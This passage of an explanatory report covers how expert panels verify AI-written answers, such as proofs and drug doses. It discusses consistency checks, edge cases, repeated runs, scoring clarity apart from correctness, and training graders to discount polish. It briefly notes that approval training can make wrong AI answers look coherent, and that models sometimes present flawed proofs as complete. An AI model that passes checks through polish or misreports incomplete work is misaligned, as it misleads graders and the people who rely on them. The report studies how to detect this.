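The premises also have to match the question. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) adds a step to its automated checking that tests whether a proof addresses the assigned problem at all. It also tests whether the proof defines its objects properly and uses cited results correctly. It applied these checks to 16 proofs from First Proof's second batch, 13 of which were flawed. The other three are too few to show how often such checks reject correct proofs.

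Consistency may be the easiest of the five checks for a model to pass without being right. Training on human approval may remove contradictions from wrong answers, as it did in Wen and colleagues' flawed reading experiment. A panel should therefore measure again how well consistency predicts correctness whenever it starts grading a new model.

### Edge cases

An edge case is an extreme or unusual situation where a general claim should still hold. In Ma and colleagues' collection, a proof by DeepSeek-R1 included the false claim that a certain quantity is never negative, which simple counterexamples disprove. The automated grader tended to treat false claims like this as missing justifications and give partial credit. Testing the claim on one or two values would have shown that it could not be justified.

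A sample problem from Schmitt and colleagues shows why the choice of test cases matters. The task is to find a formula that counts graphs of a certain kind for every whole number g from 2 upwards. The general formula correctly gives 9 at g = 3 and 114 at g = 8, but at g = 2 it gives 3 when the true count is 2. A full solution must list g = 2 separately, as GPT-5's did. An answer without this exception would be wrong but would still pass the benchmark's own numerical questions, which use g = 3, 8 and 10,000.

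A claim that fails one edge case is therefore wrong as stated, but passing a few is only weak evidence that it is right. The main difficulty is knowing which cases to try, which takes expertise. *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (Glickenstein, 2026) lists failure to test edge cases and mistaking fluency for correctness among the marks of non-expert AI use. A panel's most experienced member can list two or three cases for each question, and the other graders can then check every answer against them. For the antibiotic, these might be a patient on dialysis and one who is severely obese.

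### Agreement between repeated answers

If a panel has access to the model, it can ask the same question again and compare the answers. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 prove Euclid's propositions three times. Experts reviewed the suspected errors and found that 26 of the 1,395 proofs were wrong, but the model did not fail on any proposition all three times. If the first proof was wrong, a second attempt would therefore often have given a different result.

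The errors weren't independent, however. Four propositions were wrong in two of the three runs, whereas independent errors at these rates would have produced about 0.5 such propositions. Schmitt and colleagues also found that different models sometimes took the same invalid shortcut, which can create a false sense of consensus.

Agreement between two runs of a model is weaker evidence of correctness when the runs tend to share errors. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model recommends the right dose on 80% of questions, and a second run repeats a right dose 95% of the time. If the second run repeats a wrong dose only 10% of the time, agreement between the runs has a validity of .82. If it repeats a wrong dose 60% of the time, the validity falls to .43. In that second case, the answer is right 86% of the time when the runs agree, hardly better than the original 80%, and only 33% of the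 time when they disagree. A grader therefore has good reason to look closer when the runs disagree, but should give little credit for agreement.

Rerunning a model to see whether it gives the same answer takes almost no expert time when the answer is a dose or a date. Long arguments are harder to check this way, because two correct ones can take different routes. In Li and colleagues' study, even proofs from different runs of the same model cited sets of earlier results with an average similarity of only about .68, where 1 means identical. The method also doesn't work for human answers in a blind batch, since the panel can't get repeat answers from the people who wrote them.

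### Scoring clarity separately

Clarity is part of an answer's quality, even when graders discount organization and vocabulary. A nurse who misreads a muddled answer may give the wrong dose even though the right one is in the text. Mathematicians have made a related complaint about AI proofs. Li and colleagues quote the criticism that these proofs are "not written for humans" and cite an open letter in which 25 Fields medalists argued that solving problems is only a means to understanding.

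Clarity also affects how easily people can judge correctness. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) compares two sets of results from OpenAI. The first was released in May 2026, and five mathematicians rewrote the model's argument so that people could evaluate it, then evaluated it themselves. The second came out in August with proofs that a computer could check, but one of its results was still in dispute four weeks later.

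These are good reasons to score clarity, but not to let it raise the score for correctness. In formal mathematics, correctness can be judged entirely separately from clarity, because a program can check a proof however badly it reads. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) describes how its author translated an argument into the formal language Lean, and the check showed exactly where the proof failed.

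Abouzaid and colleagues asked human referees to give the most weight to correctness and to comment separately on exposition and citations, but the final rating combined all three. In a chart of the results from the Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences, "minor revisions" can mean either mathematical errors or inadequate citations. A reader who only wants to know whether the mathematics is right would need a separate score for correctness.

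The panel first has to decide whether to count a missing step as a correctness problem or a clarity problem. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses two standards. For olympiad solutions, leaving out a nontrivial argument is a substantial error. For research-level proofs, it is minor if the solution states the needed claim and gives a coherent route to it, and nobody has found a reason that route fails. Under the research standard, a request for more detail is not evidence that the proof is wrong. Either standard can work, but graders who use different ones will disagree about the same answer.

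Adding the two scores together lets clear writing make up for a wrong answer again. Suppose correctness counts for 70% and clarity for 30%, both out of 10, and the pass mark is 5. An answer with a wrong dose that earns 3 for correctness and 10 for clarity gets 5.1 and passes. It is safer to set a minimum for correctness and use clarity only to rank the answers that reach it. A correct but muddled answer can still pass, but someone can fix it by rewriting it.

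If an answer is too unclear to check in the time available, the grader should be able to record "could not verify" instead of guessing. A panel can also penalize wrong answers for the time they waste. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), First Proof's third batch allowed negative scores for incorrect solutions, while blank submissions and partial results labeled as partial received zero for correctness. A system that presented a wrong proof as complete could therefore score lower than one that submitted nothing.

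The study by Oliveira and colleagues showed that separate boxes on a form don't guarantee separate judgments. Having graders decide on correctness before they score clarity, or having different people score clarity, should help. The panel can test this with its rewritten pairs, which differ only in their prose. If the separation works, the better-written answer in each pair should score higher on clarity and the same on correctness.

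## Training graders to reweight cues

The grader in the last example weighted the four cues almost perfectly for human answers and badly for AI ones. Telling the grader to ignore vocabulary and organization may not change this, because the habit comes from years of reading in which it worked. Psychologists have tested whether people can unlearn such habits and which kinds of feedback help.

### Unlearning a cue

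The coloured-statement experiment described earlier, from Unkelbach's *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007), shows that people can reverse how they interpret a cue within one session. Participants practised on easy statements, such as "Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher", and learned after each one whether they were right. Those who had seen all the false statements in strong colours (the reversed condition) then distrusted new statements in strong colours. The effects of contrast were large, between 1.09 and 1.65 standard deviations.

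Unkelbach had already reversed a similar habit in memory judgments, where people usually take ease of processing as a sign that they have encountered something before. In the two experiments of *The Learned Interpretation of Cognitive Fluency* (2006), training linked "old" or "yes" responses to items that were hard to process. Afterwards, participants classified hard items as old more often than easy ones.

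According to *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect* (Unkelbach and Stahl, 2009), repetition automatically makes a statement easier to process, but how people interpret that ease is not automatic and can change. If the same is true of polished writing, a pharmacist trained as a grader will still find a well-written answer easy to read, but can stop treating that ease as evidence that the dose is right.

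However, learning to interpret one cue differently may not change how people interpret others. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, first showed participants a set of statements, then trained them with colour contrast much as Unkelbach had. The final test mixed statements from the first set with new ones, and half of each kind had high contrast. The table shows how often the 47 participants called statements true, averaged over true and false statements.

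| What training taught | High contrast | Low contrast | Repeated | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High contrast means true | 58% | 53% | 59% | 52% |
| High contrast means false | 62% | 69% | 74% | 57% |

The reversal worked for contrast, though the effect was much smaller than Unkelbach's (0.38 standard deviations). It did not carry over to repetition. Participants who had learned to distrust high contrast trusted repeated statements even more than the other group did. In another experiment, Silva and colleagues tried to teach people directly that repeated statements were false, but participants still called 62% of repeated statements true in the final test, compared with 54% of new ones.

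Unkelbach had found the opposite in his third experiment, where a reversal did transfer from contrast to repetition, but only repetition varied in the final test. Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, suggest that people can tell sources of fluency apart when they occur together, and then rely on the one that seems most relevant to the judgment. In their experiments, repeating a statement's content affected judgments of truth more than contrast did, while contrast affected judgments of beauty more.

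Graders always see several cues at once, and good organization seems much more relevant to correctness than the colour of the letters. Graders who have learned to discount long words may therefore not discount headings, so a panel's training needs separate examples for each group of cues.

### How fast people adapt

*Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) summarizes decades of experiments in which people learn to predict something from imperfect cues. In one of them, by Peterson, Hammond and Summers (1965), 29 nurses made 200 predictions from three cues and saw the right answer after each. For the first 100 trials, the cues had weights of 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Within 20 trials, the nurses were weighting the cues in the right order. The experimenters then swapped the weights of the best cue and the worthless one. After the swap, the nurses did not weight the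 cues in the right order until the third block of 20 trials.

How well a cue predicts correctness can also change gradually, for example if a developer keeps updating a model. In *Learning in a changing environment*, Speekenbrink and Shanks (2010) reported three experiments in which the relations between cues and outcomes changed. Participants responded to both abrupt and gradual changes, and there was no evidence that they adapted to the two differently. They also had good insight into what they had learned.

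People may find it easier to stop trusting a cue than to start. In a 1972 study that Holzworth lists, Brehmer and Lindberg changed the validity of a single cue partway through. Participants adjusted faster when the cue became less predictive than when it became more predictive. But it seems harder to learn that a cue has become negatively related to the outcome. Naylor and Clark found in 1968 that people who learned negative relations consistently underused them, apparently because they expected related quantities to rise together. This is another reason for a panel to teach graders to discount most cues rather than reverse them.

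### From laboratory tasks to expert answers

Unlearning a cue is probably harder in expert grading than these tasks suggest. In Unkelbach's reversed training, contrast predicted falsehood perfectly. In the four-cue example, the validity of vocabulary falls from .30 to zero, which is much harder to notice. After 50 answers, even a grader who remembered every one perfectly would estimate a near-zero validity with a standard error of about .14, and so could not reliably tell a worthless cue from one with a validity of .25.

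Expert answers also take longer to judge than trivia. The nurses needed 40 to 60 trials to reorder three cues. At ten minutes an answer, that many trials would take 7 to 10 hours, and graders would need a verified verdict after each one.

The names of cues can also affect how well people use them. In a 1971 study by Miller, also in Holzworth's bibliography, people predicted students' examination results from three cues and were told how strongly each correlated with the results. The correlations were +.48 for a mid-term test, −.32 for an essay and +.18 for a test of coolness in examinations. Participants whose labels conflicted with these correlations did worse than those whose labels fitted, although both groups were given the same figures. Only the statisticians were unaffected. "Well organized" is such a label, because it sounds like a virtue even when the table beside it lists a validity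 of zero.

Finally, a reversal may not last outside the training session. Silva and colleagues discuss the possibility that the old association survives training and the new response appears only where people learned it. They tested participants immediately after training. A grader could likewise do well in a workshop and then return to old habits at work.

### Which feedback helps

With *outcome feedback*, judges see the right answer after each case. Another kind of feedback shows them their own weights, and *task information* shows them how the cues actually relate to the criterion. Karelaia and Hogarth compared these in the learning studies they collected, which gave judges an average of 103 trials. They measured progress by G × R_s, the product of matching and consistency, which leaves out how predictable the task is.

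| Feedback | Environments | G × R_s at the start | Gain | Start plus gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task information | 19 | .35 | .35 | .70 |
| None | 10 | .49 | .28 | .77 |
| Judges' own weights | 25 | .48 | .25 | .73 |
| Outcomes | 92 | .53 | .17 | .70 |
| All | 131 | .51 | .20 | .71 |

(The rows add up to more than 131 because some studies combined several kinds of feedback.)

Judges who received task information gained the most, but Karelaia and Hogarth warn against comparing the gains directly, because the groups started at different levels. The last column shows that these judges started lowest and ended at about the same level as the others. They may have gained most because they had the most room to improve.

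Task information still had an advantage in regressions that controlled for the starting level and for features of the task, adding between .08 and .12 to the gain in G × R_s, depending on the method. Neither outcome feedback nor showing judges their own weights had a detectable benefit. The result for task information is less secure because it was not significant when the measure was the gain in achievement, r_a.

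Individual experiments had similar results. Todd and Hammond (1965), also in Holzworth's list, had 72 students estimate a number from three features of a drawing. Students who could compare their own use of each cue with its real validity did better than students who saw only the right answers. Adding the right answers didn't help further. In Newton's 1965 study, people predicted students' grades from four cues, and accuracy improved significantly in the three feedback conditions that included the real validities.

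Outcome feedback was enough in Unkelbach's experiments, where it made the relation between contrast and truth clear. When there are several weak cues, a grader learns very little about any one of them from each outcome. A table of cue validities gives the grader what the panel has learned from hundreds of verified answers, which the grader could not work out from a few dozen.

Most of these experiments used two or three artificial cues that did not overlap. In a preliminary analysis, Karelaia and Hogarth found that task information was more likely to help when cues overlapped, as they do in real answers.

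### Blind scoring

A training session can start with graders scoring AI answers that the panel has already checked for correctness, without seeing the verdicts. The answers should come from the model and the kind of task that the panel will grade next. Graders should work under their usual time limit, because with more time they could check everything, and their scores would not show how they normally judge.

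If the panel has already estimated each grader's weights, the scores it used can serve as the baseline. Otherwise, about 60 answers are enough for a baseline, as long as the validities come from a larger verified set. With 60 answers, four unrelated cues and a consistency of .80, each of the grader's weights has a standard error of about .08. The standard error of matching is about .10 when matching is near .31 and about .07 when it is near .70. A rise from .31 to .70 would therefore be detectable even for a single grader. Heavily overlapping cues would require more answers.

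The panel should also choose at random which half of the graders to train first. Judges who received no feedback still improved in the studies that Karelaia and Hogarth collected, so a rise in the trained graders' matching could come from practice alone. The other half can score the same answers on the same dates and be trained afterwards.

### A table for each grader

Next, each grader sees how each cue relates to correctness, next to how they used that cue themselves. Percentages and points are probably easier to understand than correlations. This table describes the grader from the four-cue example, assuming that 70% of the human answers and 70% of the AI answers are right, that half of the answers are high on each cue, and that the grader's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points.

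| Cue | Human answers right, cue high / low | AI answers right, cue high / low | Points this grader adds when the cue is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 84% / 56% | 70% / 70% | 1.4 |
| Organization | 84% / 56% | 70% / 70% | 1.4 |
| Length | 88% / 52% | 61% / 79% | 1.8 |
| Decisive step | 93% / 47% | 93% / 47% | 1.8 |

The strongest evidence is for including the column on AI answers, which is the task information. The last column would probably do little by itself, but it shows graders which of their habits conflict with the facts. The column on human answers shows where those habits came from. It also makes the session less insulting to experienced graders, because it shows that their judgment was good for the answers they learned on.

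Miller's result suggests that numbers alone won't persuade everyone. The trainer should therefore also explain why organization no longer helps graders tell correct answers from incorrect ones. For example, the model adds headings just as easily when it gives the wrong dose as when it gives the right one. Miller did not test whether an explanation helps, so a panel should not replace practice with one.

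The trainer should also tell graders what the panel decided about each cue. In this example, graders should give no credit for vocabulary, organization or length, and should base the grade mainly on the decisive step. Without that instruction, a grader who reads the row on length may start penalizing long answers, which the panel decided against.

### Answers that separate polish from correctness

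Graders then practise on answers in which polish and correctness vary independently. For each question, the panel starts with a correct answer, adds an error to a copy, and writes a plain and a polished version of each, making four answers in all.

If a training set has equal numbers of polished right, polished wrong, plain right and plain wrong versions, the correlation between polish and correctness is zero, so neither trusting nor distrusting polish helps graders. If it has only polished wrong and plain right versions, the correlation is −1, as it was between contrast and truth in Unkelbach's reversed training, and graders would learn that polish is a sign of error.

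Showing two versions of an answer side by side makes the difference between style and content easier to see. The panel can use four kinds of pair:

| Pair | What it teaches |
|---|---|
| Polished and wrong, plain and right | Polish can hide an error |
| Polished and right, plain and wrong | Plain writing is not a sign of accuracy |
| Polished and right, plain and right | Both deserve the same score for correctness |
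| Polished and wrong, plain and wrong | Both deserve the same low score |

Graders should give a separate verdict on each answer, because half of the pairs have no single winner. The trainer reveals which answers are wrong only after graders have given their verdicts, and points to the exact sentence or figure where each answer goes wrong. Pointing to the error teaches graders where to look, in addition to giving them the ordinary outcome feedback of "correct" or "incorrect".

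Each grader should see only one pair from any question, since the feedback reveals the answer. Sixteen questions provide four pairs of each kind, and grading them takes about four hours at 15 minutes a pair. The kind of polish should vary, with some pairs differing mainly in vocabulary, some in organization and some in length, because a lesson about one may not transfer to the others.

### Practice on substantive checks

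A grader who stops using polish needs something else to judge by. In the four-cue example, a grader who only stopped rewarding the surface cues reached an achievement of .30 on AI answers, while one who also gave the decisive step more weight reached .40.

The panel should choose one or two checks that predict correctness well in the AI answers it grades and that fit into the time limit. For the antibiotic question, the pharmacist could recompute the clearance and then see whether the recommended dose is right for it. Graders should practise these checks on new answers under the time limit, and record the result of each check before they give a score. The trainer can then tell them whether they did each check correctly, which teaches them more than hearing whether they guessed the overall verdict.

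There is some evidence that people learn more when they have to find the cues themselves, as a grader does when carrying out a check. In the studies Karelaia and Hogarth collected, G × R_s rose by .47 when judges had to work out the values of the cues and by .17 when experimenters supplied them. But the first group covered only 13 environments and started at .08, compared with .56 for the second. The difference in improvement was significant in only one of the three regressions that adjusted for the starting level.

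If graders can't finish the checks in ten minutes, the panel has to give them more time or fewer answers to grade. Training won't fix a lack of time, and graders under pressure will probably judge answers by how well they're written.

### A fresh test set

Finally, all the graders score another set of verified AI answers, to questions not used earlier in the session, so that nobody can score well by remembering which answers were wrong. Half the graders can take one set before training and the other after, while the rest take them in the opposite order. That way, a difference in difficulty between the sets won't look like an effect of training.

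The graders should get no feedback during the test, because they get none in their ordinary work and its absence can change how people use cues. In a 1971 study listed by Holzworth, Brehmer and Lindberg found that when feedback stopped, people's judgments followed a cue more closely and shifted more for a given change in it.

The panel should hold back some of the test answers for a month, then mix them in with ordinary work. If matching is high at the end of the workshop and low a month later, the training has probably not carried over to ordinary grading. The panel could then try short practice sessions inside the usual grading software instead of another workshop.

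### Telling success from overcorrection

Matching on AI answers should rise after training, but that isn't enough to show that the training worked. The next table compares three graders, using the validities from the four-cue example. The successful grader gives vocabulary, organization and length weights of .05 each and the decisive step .60. The overcorrected grader gives the same four cues weights of −.30, −.30, −.40 and .45. If the weights reflect what really moves the scores, the last column shows how a score changes when a rewrite raises only vocabulary and organization, by one standard deviation each.

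| Grader | G, AI answers | r_a, AI answers | r_a, human answers | Effect of rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | .31 | .14 | .62 | +1.4 points |
| Successful | .89 | .29 | .35 | +0.2 points |
| Overcorrected | .77 | .31 | −.12 | −1.2 points |

The overcorrected grader's matching has more than doubled, and its achievement on AI answers is slightly higher than the successful grader's. This happens because long answers are more often wrong in this batch, so a general dislike of polish is partly rewarded. A panel that looked only at AI answers would count this grader as a success and miss the problem, which is visible in the other two columns.

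The panel can test for this with rewritten pairs that the graders haven't seen and that differ only in style. Scores should hardly move in either direction. The panel should decide beforehand how large an effect it can tolerate. Suppose the limit is half a point and the measured effect is +0.05, with a standard error of 0.20. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about −0.34 to +0.44, within the limit. With a standard error of 0.40, it would run from −0.73 to +0.83, and the panel could not say whether the training had worked.

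The panel also needs to look at each grader separately, since opposite errors can cancel out in the average.

The most direct sign of overcorrection is that graders reject correct polished answers. Suppose a batch consists of polished answers, 80% of them right. These are the invented results of two training programmes:

| | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
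| Before training | 95% | 60% | 84% |
| After programme A | 93% | 25% | 89% |
| After programme B | 70% | 25% | 71% |

Graders trained under either programme reject the same share of wrong answers, but those trained under programme B now also reject nearly a third of the right ones. Because most answers are right, programme B has made the panel worse than it was before training. A report that gave only the share of wrong answers rejected would hide this difference.

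Graders may also become stricter or more lenient with all answers, which is a separate problem from misusing polish. In the experiment by Silva and colleagues, participants in the reversed condition called more statements true overall than those in the other condition. The panel can tell the two problems apart by comparing the grades given to correct polished answers and correct plain ones. If graders mark down both equally, the panel should reset the pass mark or discuss standards. If they mark down only the polished ones, they need more training pairs in which the polished answer is right.

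### When to measure again

The table of validities describes one model's answers to one kind of task, so it goes out of date when either changes. A new model may write at a different length when it is unsure, or may have learned to pass a check that used to expose errors. A panel that moves from dosing questions to diagnosis questions also needs new figures, even with the same model. In both cases, the panel should verify and code a new set of answers before training graders, who could learn the wrong weights from the old table.

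Developers can also change a model without announcing it, and graders' use of the cues can shift over time. Every few months, the panel should therefore verify a random sample of perhaps 60 recent answers and recalculate matching. This gives only a rough estimate. In the example of the four cues, each weight in the regression that predicts correctness would have a standard error of about .11, so matching could easily be off by .1 or .2. If matching has clearly dropped, the panel should measure it again with a full set of answers before deciding whether to retrain the graders.

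The panel can also check whether the graders or the answers have changed by recalculating matching with the graders' recent scores and the old validities. If the result is as high as it was after training, the graders are still doing what they learned, so the answers have probably changed and the panel needs a new table. If the result has fallen, the graders have gone back to old habits or picked up new ones, and they need more practice with the existing table. This second calculation requires only coded cues and scores, not newly verified answers, so the panel can do it more often.
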